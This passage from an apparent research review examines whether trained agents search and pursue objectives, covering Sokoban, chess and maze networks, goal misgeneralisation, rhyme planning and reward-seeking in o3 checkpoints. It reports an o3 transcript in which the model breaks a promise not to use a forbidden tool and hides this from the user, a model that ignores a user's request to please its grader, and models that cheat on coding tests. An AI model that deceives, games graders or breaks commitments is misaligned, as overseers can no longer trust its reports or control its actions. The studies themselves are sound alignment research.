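The three papers agree on most of the facts but interpret them differently. Bush and colleagues liken the process to a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues lean towards the view that the network improves a single plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies two routes represented at the same time and a mechanism that picks one, both of which Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for without success.

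It also compares the network with conventional search algorithms, which need a representation of states, a model of what each action leads to, a heuristic for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. The path channels can represent states, the extension kernels and stopping signals serve as a partial model, and the preference for straight lines is a heuristic. The value function is harder to find. The paper treats the strength of the path activations as something like one, but an experiment by the same researchers shows that this strength measures little.

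The researchers set up a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote most of both routes into the network's memory, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it chose the shorter route. So the network favours whichever route connects first, or more strongly if both connect at the same time, rather than comparing their lengths. The shorter route usually connects first because routes grow by one square at a time.

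Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, doesn't compare route lengths either, so this is not a decisive argument against search. It explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and stops at the first route that reaches the goal. A head start would mislead it in the same way. The question is whether checking that a route connects a box to a target is enough of an evaluation. It probably isn't under the definition that Taufeeque and colleagues use, which requires selecting the plan with the highest predicted value. The answer is less clear under the 2019 definition, which allows a simple test of success as an objective but requires the network to represent that objective explicitly.

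The most reasonable reading is that the network searches for a workable route for each box. It extends several candidate routes, abandons those that hit obstacles, and suppresses the rest once it has settled on one. There is much less evidence that it compares complete solutions to a level. When two boxes were headed for the same target, the network first represented the conflicting plans and then rerouted one of the boxes, which looks more like revision than a choice between finished solutions.

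A level with two routes for the same box could show whether the network revises a single plan or searches among options. Both routes would connect at the same moment and with equal strength, but one would block a different box much later. If the network revises a single plan, it should settle on either route and change it only if a conflict appears. If it searches, it should keep both routes active until information about the blocked box reaches them, then drop the harmful one. Moving the other box so that the harmless route becomes the harmful one should reverse the choice. Researchers could then look for the activation that carries this information and edit it without changing the board. If that also reversed the choice, they would have found the missing comparison of values.

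### Look-ahead in a chess network

The DRC has only about 1.3 million weights, and its board-shaped memory makes it easy for routes to spread from square to square. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search, but the researchers switched off the search to study the network alone. Unlike the DRC, the network had learned from moves that an earlier version of the engine chose using tree search, so its training rewarded it for imitating a search.

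The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied its activations for a single square into the network's run on the original puzzle. Copying the activations for the square White moves to on its second move lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Copying those for most other squares had a much smaller effect.

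Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. A probe predicted the destination of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. This is good evidence of look-ahead, but they followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

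Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles with alternative lines to test whether the network processes more than one. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to process both. It might still not compare them, since each line could add support to its own first move without the network predicting which ends better. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' turns, although the probe was not very accurate that far ahead and the results varied greatly with the type of position. Probes could also read the opponent's replies from the activations, but copying activations on those squares had no clear effect. Either the network doesn't use that information, or it uses it in a way too spread out for the method to detect.

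A look-ahead mechanism may work and still not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but another move had overtaken it by the end, even though the look-ahead was working normally. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

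The network also estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to counteract a preference for safe play in the late layers, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have incorrectly predicted the network's move in every one of these puzzles.

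## Identifying the objective the agent pursues

To meet the search criterion, an agent must form plans and also contain the standard by which it chooses among them. The Sokoban network extends some routes and abandons others, but this doesn't tell us what standard it uses to choose. Two agents could build routes in the same way and still choose differently, because one prefers short routes and the other prefers routes that pass red squares. We need to know the standard to predict which of them will go wrong in a new maze.

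Researchers can look inside the network for the agent's objective, as a value that is higher for better plans and determines which plan the agent chooses. They can also find where the network stores the location of its goal, change the stored location, and see whether the agent goes to the new one. Or they can use behaviour alone, by separating things that always occurred together in training and seeing which the agent pursues.

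### A learned value function?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, partly because the researchers think the Sokoban network represents value in its path activations. They compare these activations to a Q function (an estimate of how much reward will follow from taking a particular action in a particular state) because positive and negative activations spread along the routes, much as information about reward would, and help determine which route the network selects.

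An accurate Q function would give longer routes lower values. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a route with 13 pushes loses at least 0.6 more reward than a route with 7, and discounting reduces its final reward further. The path activations don't reflect this difference, since the network favours whichever route connects first. The researchers conclude that the learned value function differs from the training reward, but that the difference is harmless. The network is also biased towards "down", which reinforces itself more strongly than "right" and wins ties, although the reward doesn't favour moving down.

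It is doubtful that the path activations measure how good a route is. They may instead show how far the network has got in working it out. Suppose two crews are building bridges across a river, and the town will use whichever bridge is finished first. Each crew's progress predicts and even causes the town's choice, but nobody has judged which bridge is better.

### Explicit objective or built-in preference?

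The 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a mesa-optimiser more loosely, as "an AI that learns to pursue goals via internal reasoning". The Sokoban network fits this description fairly easily. Whether it meets the 2019 definition depends on what we take its objective to be.

The preference for short routes is a poor candidate for the agent's objective. The network, like breadth-first search, does not compare route lengths, so researchers have no comparison to edit and could remove the preference only by changing how routes grow.

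Connecting a box to a target is a better candidate for the agent's objective. The network has channels that mark the targets, and it extends routes backwards from them. An ordinary route-finding program similarly stores a destination, but it also checks whether a route has reached it. The network may have no separate step for this check. The target may just be an input that starts the route-building, much as a temperature reading triggers a thermostat.

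| Interpretation of the path activations | Explicit objective? | Verdict under the 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|
| They estimate how good each move is | Yes, but it leaves out the cost of steps | Mesa-optimiser with an objective slightly different from the reward |
| They are unfinished routes, which the network tests for reaching a target | Yes, a simple test of success | Mesa-optimiser that aims to connect boxes to targets |
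| They are unfinished routes, and the network has no separate test | No, the preferences come from how routes grow | Not a mesa-optimiser, although it plans |

The middle row seems most plausible, though the evidence doesn't rule out the last row. The claim to have found a mesa-optimiser is therefore defensible, but the learned value function is the weakest part of the case for it. It would be better evidence if someone could change which of two finished routes the agent chooses without changing how either one grows. If nobody can do this, the objective may not be separate from the procedure.

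Some researchers would not insist on separating explicit objectives from implicit ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a broader concept, internally represented goals, which covers both learned reward models and implicit representations that play a similar role. There is a good case that the Sokoban network has such a goal. But the distinction matters to anyone who hopes to make an agent safe by finding and correcting its objective, because a preference built into the whole mechanism can't be corrected in one place.

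### Agents that pursue the wrong thing

In the Sokoban experiments, the agent's apparent goal was close to the intended one. Other researchers have deliberately trained agents on tasks where an unintended goal would earn just as much reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

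This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. It became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment and, as a control, made the coin invisible. The original agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had been hitting the coin by accident.

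An agent can also learn to pursue something that is useful only as a means to reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

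*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar agent that collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. However, it didn't always prefer shields, and its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the simplest wrong one. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost perfectly.

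Only some failures in new situations suggest that an agent is pursuing a goal. In a three-dimensional world from the same paper, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose wrong spheres, the agent kept following it even though it could observe the penalties, which suggests a goal. The agent also failed when they turned its view upside down, but it just got stuck, so that failure doesn't suggest one.

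### Inside a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the internal workings of one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During its training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

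The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the junction where the paths split. The straight-line distance from the junction seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, although only the steps affect the reward. This looks more like a reaction to nearby cheese than a comparison of routes.

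About halfway through the network, researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore mostly affect behaviour through the cheese's position.

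Mini and colleagues could then partly steer the agent by raising just one of 32,768 activations, at the square they wanted it to reach. They measured the agent's average probability of making each correct move along the direct path to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.695 per move, an agent would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

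This is good evidence that the network represents a goal location, but not that it represents a standard for choosing plans. The researchers also subtracted the change in activations that the cheese normally causes, and this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. So their edits may change where the network detects cheese without changing its goals. An insect that flies towards light would also change course if someone stimulated the right cells in its eye, even if it never compared two flight paths.

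The network doesn't seem to have a single objective either. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context. The effects of their edits don't fit a simple picture in which the network assigns one weight to the cheese and another to the corner. Subtracting the cheese activations made the agent less likely to seek cheese, but adding them had no effect. For activations associated with the corner, only adding them had an effect.

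### Wrong goals with and without search

None of these experiments shows that the agents search, so none shows that they are misaligned mesa-optimisers. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. *Goal Misgeneralization* applies the term to any agent that could achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but behaves as if it had a different one, whether or not it represents a goal at all. The CoinRun agent might be following rules such as "move right" and "jump over obstacles", just as the lunar lander followed rules about red ground.

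Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how well two hypotheses fit an agent's path, one that the agent was heading for some goal and the other that it was following a simple set of reactions. In a grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorised route. But the test uses only the path, so it cannot distinguish a program that searched for the route from a table that stored the same moves.

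A decision tree makes the absence of search easier to check, because its policy consists of readable if-then rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents one such policy as a case of goal misgeneralisation. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved, but both were in new places during testing. The example counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the policy still heads competently for the old corner, because a policy that merely gets stuck has lost its capability.

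An agent that uses search can also pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an assistant that learns from Alice's past choices how to book flights. It scores every available flight and books the highest-scoring one, so its objective is explicit. Alice dislikes high costs, stops and night flights, but the assistant learns to favour high costs and night flights. The table shows one of Alice's training choices.

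| Flight | Alice's score: −cost − 5 per stop − 3 if at night | Assistant's score: cost − 5 per stop + 2 if at night |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both scoring rules choose the first flight, because the dislike of stops outweighs everything else. If all the flights are non-stop, the assistant will book an expensive night flight. The assistant is not a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense, because its programmers wrote the search, but a network that had learned to search could make the same mistake. The Sokoban network, by contrast, may well be a mesa-optimiser, but its objective causes little trouble. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur without internal search, and observing it does not prove that an agent searches internally.

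### How an objective can be misidentified

Alice's assistant stores its objective as three numbers that anyone can read. Researchers usually have to infer a neural network's objective, and several objectives may fit what they observe.

Good performance in training rules out fewer objectives than one might expect. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider an agent trained to find cheese that is nearly always in one corner. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of training mazes in which going to the corner and going to the cheese lead to different results. If returns range from 0 to 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training usually stops somewhat short of the best possible return, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. The corner-seeking agent may therefore be good enough whenever

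$$\alpha\le\varepsilon$$

With 1% of such mazes, for example, its average loss is at most 0.01. The wrong goal can therefore survive, but it won't necessarily do so. In CoinRun, making 2% of levels unusual made a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if training successfully minimises the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible return. In their grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea did better than standard training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

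It is also hard to guess which of several objectives an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in maze agents.

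Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach either one kind of object or two kinds in successive stages of training, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score, assuming that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time, and the ring over a diamond 73% of the time, should choose the cross over the diamond about 88% of the time. The scores predicted which object an agent would prefer with 89.73% accuracy on pairs that weren't used to fit them. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so the most recent training goal is not a reliable guide to what an agent will pursue.

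Such consistent preferences don't prove that the network contains anything like these scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores with the Elo method, which is also used to rate chess players. A player's rating predicts results well, although the player's brain doesn't use it to choose moves. Similarly, an agent's scores could summarise a collection of reactions to shapes and colours.

A more specific mistake is to take the critic for the agent's objective. In the method that Langosco and colleagues used, the training algorithm uses the critic's estimates of future reward to improve the policy. After training, the policy can choose moves without using the critic. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. This suggested that the agent's objective was to reach the end wall. The researchers tested this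 with levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, so "move right" was a better description of what the policy had learned.

The Sokoban network's critic could mislead researchers in a similar way. If its estimate does depend on the number of squares left to cross, it should fall as a route gets longer. Someone who took that estimate for the network's objective would expect the network to compare the lengths of two routes before choosing, and could not explain why a head start makes it take the longer one.

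## Judging language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents people worry about today are language models. They write out their reasoning, use tools such as a code editor, and can work on one task for many steps. Developers first train a large network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. They then give the network problems, and a grader scores each attempt, often by running tests on the model's code. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to make the text it wrote in high-scoring attempts more likely.

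For a language-model agent, each token is an action, the text so far is the observation, and one attempt at a problem is an episode. Its designers need not build in a planning routine, so it is model-free in the same sense as the Sokoban network, although unlike that network it can write notes to itself.

### What writing adds

The network produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and information only moves upwards through the stack. The top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only if the network writes them out as tokens, which become part of the input to the next pass. These tokens serve as a memory and allow long chains of computation in which each step builds on the last.

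In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a simple route-finding puzzle to measure how much this helps. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model gets a list of the connections and has to name the first stop on the way to a target at the end of one branch. For example, if the branches are A–D–G, B–E–H and C–F–I and the target is H, the answer is B. The connections near the centre don't show which branch leads to H, so the model has to connect H to E and E to B.

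Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 beat guessing on branches of up to seven steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning on branches of a single length. Models taught to trace the route in writing solved branches of twenty steps, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates. The lower limit without writing seems to come from what training can discover, because models trained on five-step branches went on to solve some branches of up to eight steps, while models trained on six, seven or eight steps from the start never beat guessing.

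A long written route is not evidence of search. These models learned to work backwards from the target, and every stop has only one way back to the centre, so there were no wrong branches to rule out. A model that worked forwards could also get the right answer, but by considering options and rejecting those that fail. For example, it could follow A to G, find that G is not the target, and try B.

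### A search in writing

A transcript in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to fitting the 2019 definition. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finish a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers had previously fine-tuned the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.

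In its written reasoning, the model went through the following steps:

1. It recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, and proposed reporting that it could not finish the task honestly.
2. It asked whether the grader would pass that response, and predicted that the unit tests would fail.
3. It dropped the proposal.
4. It decided to make the promise and use the tool anyway, and described this as deception. It then did so without telling the user.

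The transcript contains options, a prediction of where one would lead, a standard for judging it, and a choice. The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that such reasoning happens but not how often. On their tests for this kind of behaviour, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least some cases the model aimed at the grader without writing about it.

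### Is a written search internal?

The 2019 definition requires a system to search internally, and one could object that the text a model writes is output. On this view, the search belongs to the network and its text together. People can also read the text, limit its length or erase it, which they can't easily do with activations.

The reply is that this boundary is arbitrary. The Sokoban network carries activations from one move to the next, and those count as internal. A language model's text also carries information from one step to the next, in a form that people can read. No programmer wrote a rule for proposing an honest report or for predicting that the tests would fail, so the language model did both itself. But when a program samples a hundred answers from a model and keeps the one that passes a check, programmers wrote the search, as they did in AlphaZero.

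The reply seems right about classification, since the trained agent normally works with its notes. The objection still matters in practice, because a search that people can read is much less worrying than one they can't, but only if the text shows what actually determined the action.

A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a blog post by Anthropic's researchers, noted that this looks like planning backwards, where the model settles on a number and then writes steps that lead to it, so any options it rejects in those steps were never really under consideration.

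Researchers could test whether the model's written evaluation affects its choice by editing the text. In the o3 transcript, they could replace the prediction that the tests would fail with a prediction that the grader would accept an honest report, then let the model continue. If the model now reported honestly, the written evaluation had affected its choice, but if it still broke the promise, something else had determined that choice. The Sokoban interventions use the same logic, but this test needs no probe.

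### Does imitating a search count?

Human text is full of people weighing options, so a model may write "let's try B instead" simply because people write that. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". They think that training has to turn these models into optimisers and that this is hard, partly because optimisers of a fixed objective are a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems. That last argument is weak, because systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare and training still produces them.

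Hägele and colleagues' experiment is more informative. They hand-wrote an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and trained transformers to predict each step from the current position. They then ran the transformers for many steps, with each prediction determining the next position. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but the consistent part of their error shrank much faster than the random part. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

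They present this as an attempt to train mesa-optimisers, but it is doubtful that the networks meet the search criterion. With only one function to learn, a network could memorise which way to step from each position, without comparing steps or representing the lowest point. Such a network would be a controller, like the guided missile.

A model that imitates search should count as searching only if what it writes about each option depends on that option, and its choice depends on what it wrote. A model that writes "let me check that" and then approves everything has copied only the wording of a search. If both dependencies hold, it doesn't matter that the model learned the procedure from people, just as it doesn't matter that a chess player learned to calculate from a book.

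Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect a real connection between a model's written reasoning and what it does. The grader scores results, not whether the reasoning sounds human, so training makes checks that catch mistakes more common. But it would also reinforce any other writing habit that happened to raise the score.

### The claim about GPT-3

Some people argue that every large language model since GPT-3 has been a mesa-optimiser, because these models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, years before companies used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length.

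This shows that GPT-3 meets the learning criterion. It doesn't show that GPT-3 searches, for the same reason that the bandit experiments didn't show search. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a network may just recognise a translation exercise and continue it. Most of what these models write, such as the next sentence of a sports report, gives even less reason to think that they compare options.

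Defenders of the claim can reply that they are using the term in a weak sense, and that even a model without reinforcement learning can write out a search if its prompt calls for one. This is true, but it makes the claim much less interesting. A model that searches only when continuing a text about someone searching has no standing tendency to search. Someone who fears that a model will look for ways around its restrictions wants to know whether it has that tendency.

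### Goals that come from the prompt

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program run faster. The agent proposes three changes, estimates how much time each would save, and picks the best. If the user had asked for lower memory use, it would have chosen differently. This agent passes Wentworth's test for general-purpose search, because replacing the goal changes the plan. We can apply the test without first finding the goal in the agent's activations, because the user typed it.

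Under a literal reading of the 2019 definition, the user's request is a mesa-objective. The network uses the request to choose among options, and the definition does not require an objective to be permanent or stored in the weights.

The opposing view is that a request is an input, like the position of the cheese for the maze network, and that training produced a tendency to adopt some goals from prompts and refuse or ignore others. If the prompt alone determined an agent's goals, people could correct a misaligned agent by rewriting the prompt, and misalignment would be little cause for worry.

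In another of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The late o3 checkpoint wrote that it would disregard the request, and it satisfied the grader. The prompt contained both standards but not whatever made the model prefer the grader's.

It is therefore reasonable to call the user's request the objective of a particular search, but not to assume that it is the agent's general objective. To learn about the general objective, researchers have to give the agent requests that conflict with something else it might care about.

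### Planning before anything is written

A model may also plan within its network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, writes rhymes. They trained a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then used it to choose which activations to alter in the original model.

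Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. The intervention worked only at the line break. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one case, a line about a peaceful night became one about a green meadow.

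This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses an ending and writes towards it, but it is less clear how often it does this. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the activations at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme of the second line in many of the models, and often the words before the rhyme as well. They concluded that implicit planning is universal.

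However, changing the activations at the rhyme word would also affect a model that doesn't plan. Such a model could write most of the second line without regard to rhyme, then use the altered activations from the end of the first line when it needed a rhyming word. The words in the middle of the second line are better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues took second lines out of context, removed the last word and asked the model to fill it in. The model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. The topic may explain part of this, since a line that follows one about a bird's wing is more likely to end in "sing" whether or not the model planned it.

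In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated the two explanations by copying in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect in every other model they tested, including Llama-3.1-70B, and those models kept relying on the rhyme word. Yet in the largest models of all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, whether or not the model used it there.

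*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce the planned word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. When writing couplets, Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters mostly met only the first requirement. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, the words it then wrote led up to that rhyme no better than the original words had. The largest of these models did plan over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a".

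The same model can plan on one task and improvise on another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B. It also found a rhyme, but its features for the rhyming word had no effect until just before it wrote that word. On a programming problem, the model wrote a comma because it was going to sort a list by its second element. When the researchers suppressed the features for the number it needed later, the model closed the bracket early and its program failed.

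Even the best of these cases does not meet the search criterion. The network represents "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time and ends up using one of them, but nobody found an estimate of how good a line each would make. The stronger activation may simply suppress the weaker one, as happened with equally good routes in the Sokoban network. These experiments also studied short pieces of text, and most did not involve models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training could increase the pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier text, including any mistakes.

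### What the models aim at

A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. This is the same problem as with the red doors. Højmark and colleagues wanted to tell the two models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Telling the model in the prompt what various parties prefer is unreliable, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that described these preferences but never how an AI behaves.

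Their early attempts changed beliefs about one party at a time and failed. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The final method uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

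$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: double, users: single})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

where $\operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm matters because a habit that a model already shows 95% of the time has little room to increase in percentage points.

The researchers tested three harmless coding habits and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, which was included as a comparison that should matter little. Testing each pairing in both directions required 36 fine-tuned models for each of four o3 checkpoints. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. A general increase in how readily the model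 absorbed documents would not explain that difference.

They then applied the method to the task with the promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise and the size of the gap on the logarithmic scale.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
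| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before the fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty, even though leadership now wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

Two results support the method. When the researchers trained models to please a particular party, it usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. It also identified models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only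 from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. However, the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets.

These results are better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's run to the wall, because the supposed goal predicted how the model would handle quotation marks, which it had no obvious reason to care about. They don't show that the model searches, since a habit of doing whatever the grader seems to like would produce the same results. They also don't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both.

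Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that steering against this representation changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. The representation could therefore be part of an objective. But it could also just supply information, like the cheese channels in the maze network, in which case we still wouldn't know why the model acts on it.

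### Consistent or random failures

An agent that steadily pursues a wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues tested whether language models fail this way by running them on the same task repeatedly, at least 30 times in most experiments. They divided the error into bias, which remains after averaging across runs, and variance, which changes from run to run. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

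Consider one software test that an agent passes in a fraction $p$ of its runs. If passing counts as 1 and failing as 0, the mean squared error is $1-p$, which splits into squared bias and variance as follows:

$$1-p=(1-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Dividing the variance by the total gives an incoherence of $p$. An agent that always fails the test scores 0, and one that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9. A high score therefore means only that an agent's failures are hard to predict, not that the agent is bad at the task.

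Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error was random. Harder questions explain some of this, but even on the same question, answers that came after unusually long reasoning were more incoherent than the rest, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

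People who expect stable wrong goals can reasonably reply that the study measured bias only against the correct answer or a passed test. An agent that wanted a high score might fix a bug in one run and tamper with the tests in the next. If the tests passed both times, the measure would record no error. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted, and that they would expect such a mismatch, where it exists, to dominate as models improve. The experiment with the promise created one, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

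Averaging the answers from several runs also reduces randomness, dividing the variance by the number of runs, and larger reasoning budgets helped slightly in most models. Averaging helps less in long tasks with irreversible steps, because an agent that has already deleted a file can't average over other attempts. The results count against assuming that an agent which pursues a goal for ten steps will still pursue it after a thousand.

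### Verdicts

| Criterion | Do these agents meet it? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes | An agent may be recognising a familiar kind of task |
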